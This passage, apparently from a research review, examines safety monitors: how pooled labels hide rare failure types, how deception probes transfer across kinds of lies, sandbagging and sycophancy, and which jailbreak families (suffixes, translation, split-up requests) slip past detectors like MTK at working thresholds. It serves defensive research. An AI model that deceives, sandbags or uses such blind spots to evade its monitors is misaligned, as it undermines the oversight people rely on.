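The collapsed-lung result is the closest to Hong and colleagues' theorem. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung and is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can do well by finding drains. The patients without drains are the hard examples, and they are also the ones in danger, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. A radiologist found the problem by auditing the classifier's misses. Simple clustering also found it, with drains appearing in 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The same method did not separate the subclasses of limb X-rays.

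Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute hidden stratification to four conditions: low prevalence, poor label quality, subtle visual features and spurious correlates such as the drain. Low prevalence may not be the most important of these. In the limb X-rays, metal hardware was the rarest subclass in the table and the easiest to detect, while degenerative disease was the most common and the hardest. The original labels marked only 60% of degenerative cases as abnormal, so the classifier learned to pass many of them as normal. Nobody retrained these classifiers on finer labels, so the study shows that gaps exist inside broad labels but not that finer labels would close them.

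*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used clustering to search automatically for subgroups in a classifier for enlarged hearts, which had shown only slight disparities between the subgroups in its patient records. The search found 15 new subgroups, in which the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%. That range distorts comparisons of accuracy, because the classifier was better at clearing healthy patients than at catching sick ones and so would look worse in subgroups with more sick patients. Anyone auditing a monitor by cluster should therefore compare recall and false-positive rates separately.

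### When finer labels stop helping

If single labels allow shortcuts, the obvious remedy is to train on type labels and merge the answers afterwards. When Chen and colleagues tried this on image datasets, accuracy rose from 89.65% to 93.15% at telling fruit from vegetables. At telling animals from vehicles, it rose from 98.42% to 99.20%, which removed about half the errors on that task.

But the benefit shrank as the number of coarse classes grew. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with five fine classes inside each coarse one, fine labels added 2.69 percentage points of accuracy with 5 coarse classes, 2.02 with 10, 0.16 with 15 and 0.01 with 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network with many coarse classes already has to learn most of the useful features. The extra data may also explain part of the decline, because the training set grew with the number of classes, and fine labels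 still helped on all 20 classes when the network had less than 40% of the data.

Fine labels helped most when there were few coarse classes, and a monitor that separates only failures from harmless cases has just two. The diminishing returns are a better argument against subdividing the categories of a guard model that already has 15 or 20.

Errors in the fine labels also reduce the gain from using them. When Chen and colleagues randomised 3% of the fine labels in the animals-and-vehicles task but kept the coarse labels correct, the gain fell from 0.78 points to 0.13. With 10% randomised, the network did worse than with coarse labels alone.

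Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, raise a more basic objection, which is that fine labels can hurt even when they are correct. They split the fine-label loss into two parts,

$$L_{\text{fine}} = L_{\text{coarse}} + L_{\text{within}},$$

where the second part penalises confusion between subclasses of the same class. A monitor trained this way pays a penalty for giving a real failure the wrong type, even though the alarm would be correct. With little data, the extra term discourages overfitting. With a lot of data and a small network, it can use up capacity that the main task needs. In their tests on small networks, fine labels tended to win when parameters were plentiful relative to examples and lose when they were not, though a larger network, AlexNet, broke the pattern at the extreme.

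Whether fine labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. They never helped when Pirovano and colleagues put cats with dogs and cars with trucks, because telling cats from dogs doesn't help tell animals from vehicles. Grouping cats with trucks and dogs with cars meant the network had to separate cats from dogs anyway, and fine labels consistently helped. Chen and colleagues used a much larger network and did get a gain on the natural grouping, but their gains on mixed groupings were bigger.

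Failure types often look more like the second grouping. A request for help with a chemical weapon resembles a chemistry student's question more than a phishing email, and a jailbreak that uses role-play resembles ordinary fiction. A monitor for such failures has to draw a separate boundary around each type. Type labels would help it find those boundaries, but they are mostly a distraction when all the types share an obvious sign that harmless cases lack.

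All of these image results are overall accuracies, so they could understate or overstate the benefit to a rare type.

### Probes on pretrained language models

Hong and colleagues' network starts from random weights and has to learn its feature detectors. A probe reads the activations of a language model that has already learned them, so the slow step in the proof does not apply to the probe.

The same counting argument can apply to the probe's weights, though. Suppose the activations contain one direction for the common sign and one for each of $k$ equally frequent types. Every training failure shows the common sign and its own type's sign, and harmless cases show neither. If the probe is a logistic regression whose weights start at zero, each training step changes a weight in proportion to how often its direction appears among the failures. The common sign's weight therefore stays $k$ times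 as large as each type's weight, and a standard penalty on large weights doesn't alter the ratio. With twenty types, a failure that shows only its own type's sign raises the probe's logit above the harmless baseline by 1/21 as much as a failure that shows both. Good representations don't prevent the probe from relying on the common sign if the training examples permit it. They help if the model also represents something more abstract, such as an intention to get round the rules, that is present even in the unusual cases.

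Pretraining makes rare types learnable from fewer examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Using that many negatives, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonest answers, averaged over the five best probes. Larger models generally needed fewer positives. But each probe had only one kind of target to learn, with no common type under the same label that it could learn instead, so the result is more relevant to typed monitors than to pooled ones.

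*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct look at failure types under a single label. The researchers collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To sort the wrong attempts, they had the model continue from points along each one, usually 8 or 16 times per point. If almost no continuation succeeded even from the start, the problem was out of the model's reach. If continuations could succeed from points before some step but almost never from points after it, that step had ruined the attempt. If they could succeed from every point checked, the attempt was a near miss.

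One probe was trained only on whether the final answer was right. On the larger model it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, but it missed some types of failure more often than others. It assigned at least a 50% chance of being correct to 80% of the out-of-reach failures, 81% of the attempts ruined by one step and 47% of the near misses. Rarity can't explain this pattern, since out-of-reach failures were the most common type and near misses the rarest. After accounting for attempt length, problem difficulty and two other variables, a gap between ruined attempts and near misses remained, at 12.5 percentage points on the larger model and 3.7 on the smaller.

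A second probe used the same activations, but for wrong attempts it was trained to predict how often the continuations succeeded. The first probe rated a ruined attempt as more likely correct than a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time, so the activations contained enough information for either ordering.

Subhnil and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the labels. They warn that the probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how training weighted the steps, and the training schedule. The labels could have contributed, because continuation rates distinguish the two types directly, since a near miss still has continuations that succeed at the last point checked.

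### Finer labels in safety classifiers

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026), a content moderation study, took 2,030 memes from a dataset with a single "hateful" label and added two labels, one for rude tone and one for intolerant content. Training on all three raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at detecting hatefulness from 77% to 82%. A model trained only on hatefulness learned less about tone, scoring 70% at detecting rudeness, compared with 77% after training on the new labels.

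Herrmann and colleagues also report that the same model missed 58% of hateful memes when trained on the single label, but only 36% of intolerant ones when trained on the new labels. That comparison is weaker because the targets differ and the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 9%, and a lower threshold would also have reduced the misses. Some of the neglect was in the original label. Only 35% of the politically intolerant memes were labeled hateful, so even a model that learned the label perfectly would have passed most of them.

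Identifying the type of failure is much harder for a monitor than detecting that there is one. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, linear probes lost 35 to 40 points when they had to choose among 16 labels instead of two. Most of that drop could come from confusing similar types, which doesn't matter if any alarm brings a human reviewer. For detection, the relevant comparison is between a probe trained on 16 labels, with its predictions merged back into two, and a probe trained on two from the start.

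Builders can now get type labels cheaply by using a language model. For *GLiGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 sorted the unsafe examples in an existing dataset into 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that errors in a few percent of automatic labels could cancel the benefit, although they tested small photographs and the threshold may differ for other data. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used mostly machine-labelled examples covering 15 harm categories and five levels of severity. People checked 4,500 of them and found 94.3% correct. The resulting guard model beat the previous best by about 4% in F1, but it also had 1.5 million training examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the finer labels alone.

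*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) keeps the two labels but uses a detailed list of harm subcategories to generate the training data. A broad instruction to write harmful prompts tends to produce a few typical kinds, and giving a separate instruction for each subcategory makes the prompts more varied. The developers also generate harmless prompts that closely resemble each kind of harmful one in topic and wording, and they measure performance by subcategory to find the weak spots. This method is meant to counter the shortcut by changing the training examples. The coarse-label network in Hong and colleagues' theorem was trained only on failures that had the common sign, and a builder who can describe failures without it can add them to the training set.

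## Whether different kinds of deception share one signal

The case against pooling is based on the premise that different types of failure have different signs. Researchers have tested this most on deception, by training probes on many kinds of lie and checking how well each probe detects the other kinds. Most of this work defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says when it has no reason to lie, so honest mistakes don't count.

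A probe that separates one kind of lie from honest answers almost perfectly can do no better than guessing on a second kind, and can tend to score a third kind as more honest than the honest answers. The different kinds may have nothing in common inside the model, in which case each needs its own probe. Or they may share a signal that the usual training methods fail to isolate, in which case one well-trained probe could catch them all.

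### How an instruction-pair probe works

Real lies are hard to collect and label, so many probes learn from instructions to lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Take about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert each statement as the model's reply under two different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
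3. Record the activations at one layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply except the last five, and average them.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which of the two prompts the model received.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can't use their wording to tell them apart. Leaving out the last few tokens also prevents it from relying on whether the statement is true, since "The blue whale is the..." could still end either way. Only the instruction's effect on the activations differs, and the researchers treat that effect as a stand-in for an intent to deceive.

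The topic of a lie seems to matter little. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices, the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the facts explained 2.5%. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history. But every lie in that experiment used the same role-play template, and every honest prompt was a short direct question, so the probe may have learned to detect the template.

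### Sixteen probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Since the prompts matter so much, Natarajan and colleagues tried making them specific. They took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, and had a language model write a pair of prompts for each. The honest prompt for concealment, for example, asks the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the deceptive one tells it to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. They trained one probe per pair on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers. Five of the ten show the range:

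| Dataset | Honest answers | Lies | Standard probe | Best typed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 163 | 397 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 31 | 94 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 84 | 125 | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose in a test | 74 | 127 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 84 | 125 | 0.374 | 0.697 |
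| Mean of all ten datasets | | | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe averaged 0.721, only slightly better than the standard one. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for a universal detector and that organisations should match probes to the threats they care about.

A probe for one type of deception can give a different result from the standard probe for understandable reasons. In one test, the system prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked about known software faults, and the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to replies that depart from the assigned role, even honest ones.

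### Choosing the best probe on the test data

The mean of 0.797 overstates the performance an operator could expect. For each dataset, the researchers scored the typed probes on the test answers and kept the highest score, so chance inflates the mean. Their smallest dataset has 27 honest answers and 27 lies. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.7 and made independent errors, the best would score about 0.83 on that dataset by chance. With 84 honest answers and 125 lies, it would score about 0.76. The real probes' errors overlap, so the inflation is smaller, but it still favours the typed probes. The best single probe's score isn't inflated this way, because the researchers chose that probe using 150 examples held out from three of the ten datasets.

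The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, can't be due to luck. But an AUROC of 0.374 means that the standard probe tended to rank the answers backwards. Reversing its ranking would raise the score to 0.626, which is most of the gain, without a typed probe, though knowing to reverse it requires the test labels. The average gain over the other nine datasets is 0.084.

Natarajan and colleagues call the 0.797 an oracle result, a ceiling that depends on knowing the right choice, and they ran two checks on whether it is reachable. For the first, they generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds by prompting the model to deceive in that way or not to. The matched probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets. It ranked in the top three on 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance, so matching the probe to the kind does matter. But many probes scored well on the sets for evasion, hoaxes and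 forgery, which the researchers take as a sign that the probes partly detect a shared intent to deceive. Beating the standard probe is also weak evidence of a match if probes for unrelated kinds beat it too.

For the second check, they chose the best typed probe on half of a dataset and ranked all the typed probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time, so the rankings partly reflect real differences between the probes. However, they report only the chosen probe's ranks, not its average AUROC on the unused halves, which is the number that should replace 0.797.

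An operator with half a dataset of labelled lies could also train a probe on them directly. When the researchers trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of those high scores may come from quirks of each dataset, but choosing among 16 ready-made probes is still a poor use of labelled examples.

The experiment also doesn't compare typed probes with a single probe trained on all 16 pairs. The standard probe was trained on one general instruction. The results therefore show that a general instruction is a poor substitute for specific ones, but they don't show how well a probe trained on every kind would perform.

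### One probe trained on every kind

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran that comparison on Llama-3.3-70B. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They added three existing tests of strategic lying and two new sets of lies:

- In the sycophancy set, the model first answers a science question. Then a user who claims expertise in the subject states a different answer, and the model switches to agree. The honest cases have the same user and question, but the user's answer matches the model's original one.
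- In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates what the user expects, so the researchers count it as the lie.

Probes trained on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four but failed on both new sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types, well below chance. But a single probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe.

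Ying and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that lies lack a common direction, because a probe trained on one kind of lie won't necessarily isolate that direction. Suppose a lie of kind A shifts the activations by 2 standard deviations along a direction common to all lies and by 4 along a direction specific to A, and a lie of kind B does the same with a direction specific to B. A difference-of-means probe trained on A relies mostly on the direction specific to A. The table compares this model with one in which the kinds share no direction, and each shifts the activations only along its own direction, by the same total amount as in the first model.

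| AUROC | Train on A, test on A | Train on A, test on B | Train on equal parts, test on B | Train on 99% A and 1% B, test on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common direction | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.75 |
| Nothing in common | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.987 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the common direction alone would score 0.92 on both kinds, but the probe trained on A scores only 0.74 on B, which supports Ying and colleagues' point. The third column shows that the success of a jointly trained probe is only weak evidence that the two kinds share a direction. If they share nothing, the probe can add their two separate directions together and score nearly as well as if they shared one. Adding them lowers recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 98% for a specialised probe to 80% for the sum, a drop that AUROC doesn't show.

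The last column shows that when B makes up 1% of the training lies, the joint probe is hardly better on B than a probe that never saw it. A logistic regression, which Ying and colleagues used, can recover more of a rare kind of lie if it trains for long enough. Their experiment did not test this, because even the smallest of their five truth types made up about 14% of the statements (four types had about 1,200 examples each, and ethics had 4,000). Their result shows that one linear probe can cover many kinds of lie when every kind is well represented.

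To test whether the truth types share directions, Ying and colleagues erased everything in the activations that linearly predicted one type, then retrained the probes on the others. The retrained probes still transferred to some types but failed completely on others, and which ones depended on what had been erased. In a model they fitted to these results, most of the signal lay in directions shared by three to six types. These findings suggest overlapping groups, which agrees with the results of Natarajan and colleagues. Their probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies all gave nearly the same scores, while their probe for counterfeit evidence gave different ones.

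The overlap also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on ordinary truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe that detects sycophantic lies in one version of a model may therefore fail to detect them in the next.

### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

If builders could predict which kinds of lie share a signal, they would know which ones to pool. The obvious measure is the angle between two probes' directions, but in thousands of dimensions most of the angle comes from directions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

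$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test answers. It predicted the AUROC of one probe on another's data with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle.

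The high figure is less impressive than it looks. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the target kind has a near-perfect probe of its own, that probe's scores are almost the same as the labels. Agreement with the probe is then nearly the same as agreement with the labels, which AUROC already measures. On the paper's data, the weighted measure reached an $R^2$ of 0.82, while correlating a probe's scores directly with the labels reached 0.93. The measure also requires a probe for the target kind, so a builder with only a few examples of a rare lie would get a poor estimate from it.

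### Failures that come from the training data

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) give more direct evidence for a hidden common signal. They trained probes on role-play lies in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An ordinary probe scored 0.706 on one set of lies about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then limited the probe to about 15 of the 100 directions along which the training activations vary most, still fitting its weights only to role-play lies. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

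These figures are upper limits because the researchers used labelled examples of the target lies to choose the directions, though they tested on separate examples. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without seeing any target lies, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. So the role-play lies did contain a signal that carries over to the target lies, but the ordinary probe put too much weight on other things.

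von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of those other things. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected true answers from the same models in their normal assistant role. In the first test, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it. In the second, the researchers put the true and false answers under the same character's prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, for example, and the correct answer came in round ones.

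| Training data for the probe (Llama-3.3-70B) | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Paired true and false assistant replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

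The first four probes had partly learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions. In most training data an honest reply is also an obedient one, so training didn't teach the probes to separate the two. The researchers built the last probe themselves and added training questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so an honest reply is disobedient. The perfect score on obedience is unsurprising because they designed the data with that confound in mind, but the improvement under the shared prompt suggests that better data can fix much of what looks like a failure to transfer. On the other two models, the probe scored at least 0.900 in both character tests.

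Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a true statement made in the role of a flat-earther as honest, while Ying and colleagues, in their expectation-inverted set, count one made in the role of a dishonest person as a lie. A probe that detects plain falsehood, however accurate, will pass the first test and fail the second. A probe that detects disobedience would do the reverse, and would not help with sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest cases. Ying and colleagues' joint probe handles all of their sets, so it must either combine several features or detect something closer to an intent to deceive.

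### Lies that nobody asked for

Most training data for these probes consists of lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, while operators worry about lies that a model tells unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions, so they overlap substantially but are not the same.

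Probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed lies than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect instructed lies too. This is inconvenient for people building monitors, because instructed lies are easier to produce in bulk.

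Identifying the kind of lie transferred much less well from instructed to spontaneous lies. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly labelled 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but more than 99% of honest answers. A router built from instructed lies could therefore send many spontaneous ones to the wrong probe or to none. The study covers one model, and its labels for spontaneous lies come from a language model that agreed with a human rater about 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

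### False denials of knowledge

The clearest candidate for a kind of lie with its own signal comes from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that four open models produced. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested five probe designs on these denials in a Mistral model, and all five scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe that used labelled examples from the dataset scored about 0.95. Moustafa, Feser and Mai conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

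Al Zami and colleagues give reason to doubt that reading. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.109 on the same kind of lie at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, so the apparent reversal can depend on the layer the probe uses. Even the high score may be largely due to wording, since the model says it doesn't know in nearly all the lies and says it does in most honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

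To remove this clue, they compared only replies with exactly the same text, "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and some true. They tested three directions built from role-play, each the average activations for deceptive characters minus the average for honest ones. These scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions. They also built a "knowledge direction" from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same denial inserted after each. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, narrowly beat the random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies.

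This suggests that false denials are detectable partly because the model knows the answer, a signal that needn't resemble those of other lies. The evidence is limited because the lies and honest denials answered different questions, and because the instruction-pair probe did about as well on Llama, at 0.779. Adding the knowledge direction to the main role-play direction barely changed the average AUROC across the benchmark on Llama, but it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 47% to 38%.

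The same dataset shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss every lie. The instruction-pair probe that scored 0.936 caught none of the 139 false denials at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. It scored the lies higher than most honest answers in that dataset, but still below the threshold.

### Adding more kinds of lie to the training data

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether pooling different kinds of deception in training helps. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The mixture was not the best choice on any dataset at either layer they tried. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one of six datasets of lies averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

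The amount of data probably explains part of this. Moustafa and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 examples, so the mixture had only about a third as many of each kind. Al Zami and colleagues added whole datasets, so their pooled probe had more examples and more kinds. Moustafa and colleagues also ran no significance tests. To come first, their mixture had to beat the best of several narrower training sets, which is harder than beating a typical one.

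Al Zami and colleagues' experiment with role-play questions has a similar bias. A direction built from 150 questions pooled across ten families scored 0.881, while the direction from the best single family scored 0.911. But the pooled direction beat those from six of the ten families, and a builder without labelled lies would not know which family to pick.

For rare kinds, the score of 0.850 is the most useful of these numbers, because a kind missing from the training data is the extreme case of rarity. Much of the shortfall came from one dataset, the false denials of knowledge. Without it, the pooled probe averaged 0.915, level with the main role-play direction at 0.917. On this benchmark, the pooled probe detected unseen kinds of lie well on average, but did much worse on the kind whose sign was least like the rest.

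## Catching each kind of jailbreak at the working threshold

Jailbreak detectors can fail in the same way as the deception probe that ranked false denials well but caught none of them. On Llama-3-8B, the detector MTK ranked one family of attacks above harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, but it caught only one of the 500 attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports many such pairs of figures and tests whether changing the detector's reference data creates or removes blind spots.

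### How a family can rank well and go undetected

Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 8% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts is above the attacks' score, so the monitor catches none of them, while a threshold that flags 9% would catch them all.

A monitor that catches nothing at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ can therefore have an AUROC as high as $1-\alpha$, which is 0.95 at a 5% rate and 0.99 at a 1% rate. If harmless prompts and attacks both had normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean catching 63% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. But attacks in one family often share a template, so their scores can bunch together just under the threshold. For the same family on Llama-2, MTK's detection rate jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from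 5.4% to 7.6%.

That is a threshold failure, because the monitor ranks the attacks above most harmless prompts but not above enough of them. In a ranking failure, the monitor doesn't rank the attacks above most harmless prompts. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.09 on the same family on Llama-3. It scored the attacks below nearly all harmless prompts, so no reasonable threshold would help.

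An operator can fix a threshold failure by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms, an extra 22 or so per 1,000 harmless prompts in the Llama-2 case. The lower threshold applies to every prompt unless the monitor scores that family of jailbreaks separately.

### Twelve attack families on four models

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internals. MTK checks which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights, with those of unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them from the twelve attack families in the test.

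The researchers set each threshold on about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and measured false alarms on another 500. Each detector uses one score and one threshold for all attacks. The table gives MTK's AUROC and its detection rate at the 5% budget for five of the families.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffixes | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
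| Translation | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
| Evolved templates | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| Split-up requests | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| Prompts found in the wild | 0.981 / 96.3% | 0.982 / 93.8% | 0.985 / 93.8% | 0.936 / 72.5% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

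MTK's AUROC is similar across the jailbreak families, but its detection rates vary widely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed MTK, report in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* a mean AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. On the same model, the detection rates in the table run from 3.4% to 96.3%. Which attacks MTK misses also depends on the model. Mistral's version catches every suffix attack but misses about nine in ten of the evolved templates, which the Llama versions nearly always catch.

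The suffix attacks in the original data all make the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores bunch together. So the researchers applied the attack to 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% of these requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those models the suffixes caused the misses, not the topics of the requests.

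The problem extends beyond MTK. Of the 16 detector-model pairs, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate under 20%. Leaving out the suffix family reduces this to nine.

At a 1% budget, the best internal detector was the linear probe on Llama-3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average across the families and had a mean AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher mean AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Choosing between them by AUROC would therefore have meant picking the detector that caught less than half as many attacks at this budget.

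Windowed perplexity, a much simpler monitor, measures how unpredictable each stretch of a prompt's text is, without reading the model's internals. At the 1% budget, it caught every suffix attack on three of the models and 25% on Vicuna. Across all twelve families, its average catch rate was only 12% to 25%, even at the 5% budget. A typed monitor looks worthwhile in cases like this, because a narrow check with few false alarms catches attacks that a broader detector misses.

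All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some families are small. One has only 19 prompts, so although 37% were detected on Mistral, the true rate could be from about 19% to 59%. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so determined attackers would probably do better. The researchers adapted HiddenDetect and most versions of GradSafe themselves, which may explain some of those detectors' weak results.

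### Thresholds from the wrong harmless prompts

Many evaluations set thresholds on curated prompts instead of real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with a 5% budget, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions. MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations went over budget, counting windowed perplexity as a detector.

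The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain this, because equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower false-positive rates. A more likely cause for MTK and the probe is that their reference data also included Dolly prompts. Prompts that resemble the reference data get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for ordinary users' messages.

A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better, because it lets the monitor flag more real prompts than the budget allows. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2, averaged over the families, but flagged 23.6% of real prompts. With the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 57.0% of attacks and flagged 5.4% of real prompts.

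In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they applied GradSafe to whole conversations. The threshold that worked best on short, polished synthetic chats flagged 8.7% of those chats and 90.9% of real ones. The ranking was also worse, with an AUROC of 0.98 against synthetic chats but 0.76 against real ones.

That AUROC was for human-written jailbreaks. For a family of automated attacks that build up gradually over a conversation, it was 0.31, so the detector tended to score successful attacks below ordinary conversations. New calibration data would not fix this ranking failure. The detector read only the user's messages, but the harmful material usually appeared in the model's replies.

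The mismatch can also make a threshold too strict. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests guard models on instructions to robots, first with thresholds set on harmless chat prompts and then with thresholds reset on 71 harmless robot instructions. Resetting the thresholds closed most of the gap on the group of harmful instructions where AUROC was already between 0.98 and 1.00. On another group, where AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96, each guard still let through 50% to 90% of the runs when it could flag at most two of the 71 harmless instructions. Allowing seven reduced the range to between 13% and 62%. The misses in the first group came mainly from a badly placed threshold, while those in the second also came from the guards being worse at ranking harmful instructions above harmless ones.

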